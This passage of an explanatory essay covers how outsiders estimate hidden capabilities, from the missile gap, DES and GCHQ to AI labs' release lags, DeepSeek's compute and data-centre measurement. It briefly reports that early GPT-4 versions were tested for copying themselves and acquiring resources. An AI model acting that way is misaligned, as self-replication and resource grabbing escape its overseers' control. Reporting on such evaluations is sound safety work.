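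The analysts were also puzzled that they couldn't find the expected launch sites. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the test range itself, and classed none as probable, four as possible, 12 as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated from American experience that a force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who ought to have left plenty of traces.

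His colleagues could partly explain the lack of evidence, because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. The Air Force went further and argued that intelligence collection was missing a substantial missile programme. In the formula's terms, the Air Force thought d was low, while Inlow thought λ was so high that collection should have found something even if d was low. Neither could settle the matter without better coverage.

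### What the satellites ruled out

Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, before it could photograph Yur'ya and Plesetsk, another suspected site in the north. The flights over the Soviet Union ended, but that August an American Corona spy satellite returned more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

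By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to hold ICBMs. Satellites had found three launch complexes, all unfinished and apparently meant for a newer missile. The complex at Yur'ya had eight launchers in various stages of construction, and the analysts assumed that eight per complex was typical.

Covering half the area was enough, for practical purposes, to rule out a large hidden force, though Bird and Bird write that only full coverage would have proved there was no widespread deployment. The CIA's earlier estimate of 150 launchers would need about 19 complexes. If each complex is equally likely to fall inside or outside the covered area, the chance that all 19 were outside it is 0.5¹⁹, or about two in a million. The chance of missing two complexes is 25%. Real sites don't fall at random, and the Soviets might have avoided places they knew to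 be under observation, but it would take a lot of avoidance to hide 19 complexes.

The launch record supported the same conclusion. Of 39 launch attempts at Tyuratam between January and mid-September 1961, 26 involved new types of vehicle, and only about half of those succeeded. The estimators judged that the new ICBM would probably not be ready until the second half of 1962, so the Soviet Union could use only the cumbersome SS-6 until then.

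They put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for a token salvo from Tyuratam and one operational complex, "perhaps Plesetsk". The high end allowed for a few complexes that the satellites had missed. Parkinson and Potter give the true number in mid-1961 as four. Air Power Australia's *RVSN Analysis* counts six over the missile's whole service life, four pads at Plesetsk and two at the test range. According to RussianSpaceWeb, two of the Plesetsk pads entered service only on 15 July 1961, which may account for the difference. On either count, 25 was a correct upper bound, but even the low end of 10 was too high.

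The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large ICBM force. But a government that was bluffing would also have behaved aggressively, so this evidence could hardly distinguish a large force from a bluff.

Some of the strength the Soviet Union claimed was real. The same estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe, and satellite photographs supported that figure. The agencies had been roughly right about these missiles but had greatly overestimated the number of ICBMs.

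They used a new method to predict the mid-1963 force. They could now count construction sites, and they knew a complex took around two years to build. They based the high figure on eight complexes under construction and four more by the end of the year, or 96 launchers at eight per complex, plus 25 existing launchers. They based the low figure on six complexes and two more, or 64 launchers, plus ten existing ones. They rounded these to a range of 75 to 125, and the true number was 91.

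This worked because nearly everything that could be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961. It couldn't bound what Soviet leaders would start building later. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, projections in the 1960s did not account for how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments.

### A published algorithm with unpublished reasons

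In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. The US government adopted IBM's algorithm in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and printed every step of it in the Federal Register. IBM discussed its design criteria with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, but did not publish them, out of concern that they would reveal a powerful method of attack. Coppersmith, one of the designers, described the criteria 20 years after the work in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

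DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key. Each block goes through 16 rounds of scrambling. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and looks up the result in eight small tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The rest of the algorithm is simple algebra that an attacker could undo, so the security of DES depends on the tables' contents. Many people suspected that IBM or the NSA had hidden a trap door in them.

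Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published a way of attacking such systems around 1990 and described it at length in their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference between the messages instead of the messages themselves.

This helps because the key doesn't affect the difference. DES combines message and key using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the four-bit message pieces 1011 and 0010 differ by 1001. XOR with the secret key 0110 turns them into 1101 and 0100, which also differ by 1001. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the inputs to an S-box without knowing the key.

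She can't be sure what the output difference will be, but some differences are more likely than others. Of the 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box that differ by 110100, eight give outputs that differ by 0010. If she guesses that output difference, she will be right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 16 if all 16 possible differences were equally common. By chaining such guesses, she predicts how the difference will change from round to round. If the final difference between two encrypted messages matches her prediction, the pair probably followed her pattern throughout, and she can use it to work out bits of the key.

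The more rounds there are, the less likely a pair is to follow the whole pattern. In the best pattern against DES, the difference passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and the chance of this is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found a way to skip some rounds, so that only 12 of the 16 have to match. The pattern must then succeed six times, so they estimated that the attack would need about 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, chosen messages. At a million messages a second, the target machine would take about five years to encrypt them.

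An attacker can also try all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys. Biham and Shamir's attack aroused interest because it needs far fewer encryptions. Coppersmith objects that the comparison is misleading, because an attacker can try keys on her own computers but needs somebody else's to encrypt the chosen messages.

### What the tables gave away

IBM's designers had deliberately made the attack this difficult. Among other rules, they allowed at most eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference, and they required every change of one input bit to change at least two output bits.

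Anyone with a copy of the standard could check the tables for such regularities. An S-box has 192 pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit. If its entries were random, each pair would have an 11/16 chance of giving outputs that differ in at least two bits. The chance that all 192 pairs would do so is roughly (11/16)¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁻³². The pairs aren't fully independent, so the exact figure is different, but it is still implausible that this happened by luck.

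In 1976 Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and others at Stanford found several of the rules by reverse engineering. They could tell that the tables had been designed carefully, but a trap door would also have left a pattern. Outsiders could interpret the rules only after discovering the attack themselves. DES proved much more resistant to the attack than it would have been with random tables, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about the attack, according to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library.

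In 1990, four years before Coppersmith's paper, a cryptographer could thus have put a lower bound on IBM's lead. The tables had been public since 1977 at the latest, so the designers had known of the attack, or something very like it, for at least 13 years. Coppersmith wrote that they knew of it by 1974, which makes the lead at least 16 years. He was defending his own work and said he had strong opinions about it, but the tables support his account.

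The designers had not foreseen everything. Shortly before Coppersmith's paper appeared, Mitsuru Matsui devised another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. It exploits places where simple algebra closely approximates the tables. The designers had checked each output bit for this weakness but, as far as Coppersmith could recall, not combinations of output bits. DES resisted the attack fairly well, but not as well as it could have.

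The weakness in DES was its key length, which was stated in the published standard, rather than the hidden trap door some people worried about. According to the government history quoted in the SolarSPELL article, the NSA helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so the 56-bit key made an exhaustive search 256 times easier than a 64-bit key would have.

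### GCHQ's secret lead

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to agree on a secret key first. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that this step was unnecessary. Schneier (1998) writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis took the idea from an unknown Bell Telephone researcher of the Second World War, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had added.

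Two of Ellis's colleagues found mathematical ways to do this. In 1973 Clifford Cocks described a version of what is now called RSA encryption, and Malcolm Williamson followed with what became Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people create a shared secret while others listen. For example, they openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8 and sends 8. The other secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The first then raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and each divides the result by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper could find the secrets by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

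The technical publisher O'Reilly dates GCHQ's internal reports to 1970 for Ellis, 1973 for Cocks, and 1974 and 1976 for Williamson. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea and their key exchange in 1976, and RSA followed four years after Cocks's version, according to The Aperiodical. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea, four on RSA and two on key exchange.

GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, 27 years after Ellis's first paper, although its lead lasted only six years. IBM also stayed silent about differential cryptanalysis for about four years after its lead ended. Anyone who estimates a lead from how long it was kept secret can therefore greatly overestimate it.

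The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from papers the agency itself released. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie, who had the most reason to dispute the claim, accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel. Outsiders in the early 1970s could not have found this out with the methods that worked on DES, because GCHQ had published no algorithm to examine. A cryptographer in 1975 who found nothing about public-key encryption in the open literature could not conclude that nobody had invented it. In the launch formula, λ was close to zero, so the chance of silence was close to 100% whether or not the secret existed.

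## GPT-4 and o1: estimating a hidden lead from release delays

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. For those seven months its best model was well ahead of its best released model, and it revealed the dates only at release. Outsiders can use the typical length of such delays and the pace of AI progress to estimate how far a developer's best model might be ahead of its released ones today. But few models have well-documented dates, and those that do aren't typical.

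### GPT-4's seven months

The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model. OpenAI gave only the month, so the release lag was between 6.4 and 7.4 months. OpenAI also wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before launch. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) takes this to mean that the model was available inside the company for six months.

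OpenAI was less open about the model itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the general type of model and said that its training data included public and licensed text, but did not disclose its size, its training compute or how the data was assembled. Staff revealed little more in interviews. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of a "recipe for producing magic", while Jakub Pachocki, also at OpenAI, said that the model's larger size and additional training data seemed to have made it more accurate. Epoch AI later estimated the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a factor of more than five. Outsiders therefore know GPT-4's release lag much more precisely than its training compute.

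Between August and the model's release in March, OpenAI fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This seems to have added little to its exam results. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after training on human ratings. Its ability to act on its own may have improved more. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. OpenAI noted that the released version, which the nonprofit had not tested, could take in more text and was better at solving problems.

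OpenAI also knew something about GPT-4's performance before August. Shortly after training began, it accurately forecast how well the finished model would predict text, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company can thus know some of what a model will achieve before training ends, and the release lag doesn't include that extra lead.

The length of the lag was partly OpenAI's choice. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. The extra wait would have nearly doubled the lag without changing the model's abilities.

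### From Q* to o1

OpenAI's next big advance was o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI dates the full version to 17 December.

o1's starting date is much less certain than GPT-4's. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (a 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit), traces o1 to Q*, an OpenAI project whose name leaked to the press in November 2023. By his count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. He has also heard that OpenAI was secretive about the training method while wrongly assuming other companies already knew it.

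The first public trace of the project came ten months before the preview, but this sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on the release lag of o1 itself. The project could be older, since Shlegeris writes that Q* existed "at least since" November. The finished model could be much newer, because researchers may get a method to work on small problems long before they have a product.

Newer models have the same problem. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training. If people start using a model before training ends, there may be no single day when it first works.

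### When the results come out first

A developer can also publish a model's results long before it releases the model, as OpenAI did in July 2025 with its Mathematical Olympiad model. Outsiders don't know when that model first worked, but it must have been before the announcement, so the time between announcement and release is a lower bound on the release lag.

Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally, according to Shlegeris. At that point Anthropic had no plan to release the model generally, so the public knew about its abilities but could not use them.

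| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First official results | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months |
| o1 | November 2023, as the Q* project | September 2024 | September 2024 (preview) | About 10 months for the project |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | July 2025 | Months later | At least the wait after July 2025 |
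| Claude Mythos Preview | About a month before the results | April 2026 | No general release planned | About 1 month to results, no release lag |

Each row measures something different, so averaging the last column would make little sense. Only GPT-4's lag has a documented start and end.

### Turning months into capability

Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by r points a year, and the developer releases every model L years after it first works. The best public model is then as good as the best internal model was L years ago, so it is r × L points behind:

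release gap ≈ release lag × rate of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a rate of AI progress. On this index, GPT-5 scores 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about 14 months earlier. Epoch AI plotted the best score available at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that two lines meeting at a bend fitted the trend better than one straight line. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The bend could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024, but the recent rate is more certain, with a 90% range of 13 to 18 points a year. A later analysis by Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared.

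This table shows how many points different lags would hide at the old rate, at the recent rate and at twice the recent rate.

| Release lag | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 months | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 7 months | 4.7 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 10 months | 6.7 | 12.5 | 25 |

GPT-4 offers a weak test of the method. OpenAI held it for seven months during the slower period, which gives an estimated gap of about 4.9 points. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's best public model until then, scored 118.6, so the actual gap was about 7.2 points, about 50% more than the estimate. The test is weak because both scores are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 115 to 133 for GPT-4 and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5, and because GPT-4 was one of the models Epoch AI used to calculate the rate.

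The estimate was too low partly because models improve in jumps. A developer that gains 7.2 points every 10.4 months improves by an average of 8.3 points a year. If it holds each model back for seven months, its release gap is 7.2 points about two-thirds of the time and zero the rest of the time, for an average of 4.9 points. The formula can therefore give the correct average while misstating the actual gap on almost any given day.

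For o1 the estimate was too high. The trend rose about 10 points over the ten months from November 2023, a period that includes the change in its slope. But the preview and o1-mini scored 135.2 and 136.4, only 6 to 8 points above the 128.9 of OpenAI's best earlier model. That smaller gap makes sense if the Q* of November 2023 was a promising method rather than a finished o1. However, the full version, released in December 2024, scored 142.3. If OpenAI already had a model that good in September, the gap was about 13 points.

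### If progress inside the company speeds up

Outsiders calculate the rate of progress from released models, but the gap depends on progress inside the company. If the company speeds up, outsiders will notice late.

A developer that improves by 15 points a year and releases each model after seven months would have a release gap of 8.8 points. If its internal progress suddenly doubled to 30 points a year, its public scores would keep rising at 15 points a year for the next seven months, because it would still be releasing models built before the change. Over those months the gap would grow steadily to 17.5 points. An observer tracking the release lag and the public trend would see both stay constant while the gap doubled.

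A doubling is plausible, since METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace had doubled by the summer of 2026. With a shorter lag, outsiders would find out sooner and the gap would grow less. If the lag were 2.5 months, the gap would be 3.1 points before the change and 6.3 afterwards.

### What an insider knows

Shlegeris tried to estimate insiders' advantage in a different way. He imagined choosing between a crystal ball that would tell him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months and a job at a leading AI company, with the usual access to private information. He asked what n would make the two sources of information equally useful for helping AI turn out well, and his median guess was 2.5 months.

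He says he is not very sure of this figure, though it is close to the median view of the company staff he asked. It is also specific to him because he talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears a lot of gossip, so a job there would teach him less than it would teach most readers.

The 2.5 months measure how useful the information is, not how far ahead the models are. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable things employees know concern safety: how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong, and how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. He ranks knowledge of models' capabilities second. He thinks staff no longer learn about these much sooner than outsiders, because companies now release most models soon after training and testing them. He ranks technical secrets last. He argues that companies can't have many important ones, since models anyone can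 download are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data.

Insiders don't know everything either, even about their own company, which they know best. Still, Shlegeris thinks being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive. Many insiders were as surprised as everyone else by ChatGPT's success and by how good DeepSeek's V3 model was.

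The crystal ball would reveal news from every company, while the job mostly reveals news from one. An employee might know of a model that the public won't see for six months and still prefer 2.5 months of news about the whole field. His estimate therefore isn't a release lag, so it doesn't show that companies are hiding about 3 points, or put a lower or upper bound on any company's lead.

Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. He thinks it could then grow a lot if one company pulls ahead, for example because its AI speeds up its own research. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model, and faster progress would also make each month of foresight worth more. He adds that companies may increasingly sell finished applications, which reveal less about the model underneath. Anthropic's heavy internal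 use of Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release, is only one case, but it fits the later growth better than the initial decline.

### Models that are still waiting

An average of known release lags leaves out every model a developer is still holding back. These models tend to have the longest lags, so the average is too low. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least until the trial ended, and they call such observations censored.

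In an invented example, a developer has built eight models. It released four of them after 1, 2, 4 and 6 months and has not yet released the other four, which first worked 3, 7, 9 and 12 months ago. The average lag for the released models is 3.25 months, and the median is 3.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, uses all eight models. For each release, it compares that one release with the number of models that had gone unreleased for at least as long.

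| Months since first working | Models held at least this long | Released now | Estimated share still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 45% |

Only five models count toward the estimate at four months. The developer had already released two others, and a third is only three months old, so its status at four months is unknown. The developer released one of the five at four months, which reduces the estimated share still unreleased to four-fifths of 75%, or 60%. That share drops below half at six months, so the estimated median lag is 6 months, twice the median for released models. At 15 points a year, the corresponding gap is 7.5 points instead of 3.8.

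Estimating the average lag requires a further assumption, because the data don't show what happens after 12 months. If a waiting model is equally likely to come out in any month, dividing the total waiting time by the number of releases estimates the average lag. The eight models have waited 44 months in total and four have come out, which gives an average of 11 months, more than three times the simple average of 3.25. If the developer never releases some of the models, there is no finite average, though the median still exists as long as more than half eventually come out.

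The invented observer knows how many models the developer is holding, which real outsiders often don't. A hidden model that nobody has heard of is missing from the data entirely. Statisticians call this truncation, as distinct from censoring, and the Kaplan–Meier method can't correct for it. If the observer had known only about the four released models, her estimate would again have been 3.25 months. A developer could easily fix this by stating how many models it holds and when each one first worked, without revealing anything about their abilities.

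GPT-4 and o1 probably overstate the usual lag among released models, even though released models as a group understate the lag among all models. People remember these two because they were important and OpenAI held them for a long time. Shlegeris chose them as big examples of insiders knowing more than the public, and people rarely write about minor models released after three weeks.

### Do rivals keep the gap small?

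A company that holds back a good model risks losing customers to a rival that releases one. OpenAI faced little of this pressure with GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, so about 19 months passed between the end of its training and a competitor's release of a better model. The second-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

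Seven months is now more than four times as long as a typical leader stays ahead. A model held back that long would probably be out of date by release unless it was far better than everyone else's. This is good evidence that developers who intend to sell a model have a strong reason to release it quickly. But the ranking includes only models with public scores, so two companies could overtake each other every seven weeks with the models they sell while each kept a much better one for its own research.

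Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are another check. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed one on each day from January to late May 2026. Open models took four months on average to reach the point where an earlier leader was no longer significantly better, and six months to match that leader's estimated score. The six-month figure is the better one to use with the formula, because the average gap was 8 points, which is about six and a half months of progress at 15 points a year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

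These delays show how soon other developers could match what a leading company has released. A company that keeps a model private for longer than that risks competing with a free alternative when it starts selling the model. The comparison can't show how far the company has got in private, however, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. If open models are 8 points behind the leading company's public model, and the company has a private model that is 9 points better still, open models are 17 points behind the company's best.

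Shlegeris's argument from open models, that companies can't have many important secrets, has a similar weakness. He notes that open-model developers probably relied heavily on distillation from closed models, so their scores make their own methods look better than they are. When a company stops releasing its best models, open developers can no longer distil them. They could then stay four months behind the best released model while falling much further behind the best unreleased one.

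## DeepSeek and the largest data centres: estimating capability from compute

Estimates of a developer's computing power might help outsiders judge the capability of a model it never releases, where release dates are no help. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually precise account of the computing used to develop its V3 model, which outsiders could try to check.

### Checking the V3 figures

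According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. V3 performed about as well as models from much richer American companies, and some people doubted the numbers.

Anyone can test them against other facts in the same report. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it, so the run needed about:

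6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so in 2.788 million hours DeepSeek's chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The run therefore needed 33% of their theoretical maximum. That figure is plausible, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The chips ran at only 17% of their maximum 8-bit speed, which is even easier to achieve. Even at that maximum, they would have needed 0.46 million GPU-hours, a sixth of what DeepSeek claimed.

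This check could have caught an absurd claim but not a moderate lie. If DeepSeek had used 5 million GPU-hours, its chips would have run at 18% of their 16-bit maximum, which is poor but possible. The arithmetic therefore shows only that the run could have taken as few GPU-hours as DeepSeek said.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes the claim more believable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours for a model that was no better than V3. That is 11.1 times as many as V3 used. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 10.9 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The number of active parameters accounts for nearly all the difference in GPU-hours, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek hid anything.

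*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate that V3 should have needed 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It put the cost at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper computing. DeepSeek's own dollar figure, which got much attention, is the least informative of its numbers because it depends on a rental price that DeepSeek chose.

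### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek warns in its report that the cost covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which alone would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The final stage of training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, but in that stage V3 learned to reason from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, and the total doesn't include the cost of training that model.

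The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed would supply 17.9 million GPU-hours if they ran all year, more than six times what V3's training took. The GPU-hours published for V3 are therefore a loose lower bound on the company's computing power.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total chip count were much higher. In January 2025 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis put it at around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. That many H800s could supply V3's GPU-hours in a little over two days. But the estimate included several types of chip, some much slower than others, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. SemiAnalysis also gave no derivation that outsiders could repeat. The estimate is enough to show that $5.6 million should not be read as DeepSeek's budget, but it is too weak to serve as an upper bound.

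### Fingerprints in V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the same formula, training it took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. DeepSeek advertised V3's GPU-hours in the first paragraph of its report, but the abstract and introduction of the V4 report mention neither GPU-hours nor cost.

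They don't mention the training chips either. Before V4's release, some reports alleged that DeepSeek had trained it on thousands of smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia chips that followed Hopper and that the United States restricts from export to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*.

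In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but the chip divides the work among its cores, so each number's position depends on how many cores the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the core counts as 132 for Hopper and 148 or 152 for Blackwell.

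Training then overwrites nearly all of these numbers, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce the survivors. For V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, he also ran the process on real chips. A Blackwell chip reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows exactly, and a Hopper chip reproduced none. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports the opposite result for V3, where the Hopper chip reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the Blackwell chip failed. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

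This is strong evidence that somebody used Blackwell chips to create V4's starting values. It doesn't prove that V4 was trained on them, and it can't show who owned the chips or where they were. Tom's Hardware thinks Chinese companies can legally rent Blackwells abroad. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, his public code did not yet include the data for V4-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

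DePue also estimated how many chips DeepSeek needed. He divided the training compute by what one Blackwell chip could do in two to three months at 35% of its maximum speed. For V4-Pro this gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, within a wider range of 750 to 6,000. At his price of $70,000 each, they would cost $140 million to $175 million. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048. The match is limited evidence for his method, because 35% is almost exactly the rate that V3's figures imply.

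In June the Shenzhen government said that a team led by Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, had given V4-Pro further training on 1,000 Huawei chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This is evidence about what Huawei's chips can do, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek originally trained the model. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei chips to train V5 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If it does, DePue's method may find no Nvidia fingerprint.

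### Measuring a data centre from outside

DePue could examine V4 because anyone can download its weights, the trained values of its parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders have to look at data centres instead.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centres through news, company announcements and satellite images. They recognise a site by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and adjacent electrical substation. Images taken over several months show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Permits can list the number and size of the generators, because developers in the United States usually need permission to run diesel engines or gas turbines.

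Cooling is the most useful clue, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict how much heat a unit can remove, based on features such as the number and width of its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow stated in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

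They then convert cooling capacity into IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. If they know the type of chip, they can use the IT power to estimate how many chips there are. When they don't know the type, they infer it from who was buying which chips about three months before the site opened. They think their figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in about 80% of cases.

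The method can still fail badly. When the researchers mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type, their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building, far more than it could hold. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its work harder to repeat.

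Outside measurement can also correct a claim that is too high. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, the largest data centre of his company xAI, had reached 1 GW, but a satellite image showed only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI says a site's true cooling capacity could in principle be twice what its model predicts, but even double the 350 MW would have allowed only 700 MW.

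### An upper bound for Colossus 2

By September 2026 Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of IT power and was the largest site that Epoch AI tracked. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that by November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had overtaken Colossus 2 with 1,037 MW.

We can estimate the largest training run Colossus 2 could support by assuming that all its chips are Nvidia GB200s, a Blackwell type that draws 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, which gives 2,088 watts per chip. So 946 MW could run about 453,000 chips, each doing at most 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

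The next step is to assume how long the run lasts and how close the chips get to their top speed. The low column also divides the IT power by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and the high column multiplies it by the same factor.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Chips | 324,000 | 453,000 | 634,000 |
| Length of run | 60 days | 100 days | 180 days |
| Share of top speed | 20% | 35% | 50% |
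| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 6.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |

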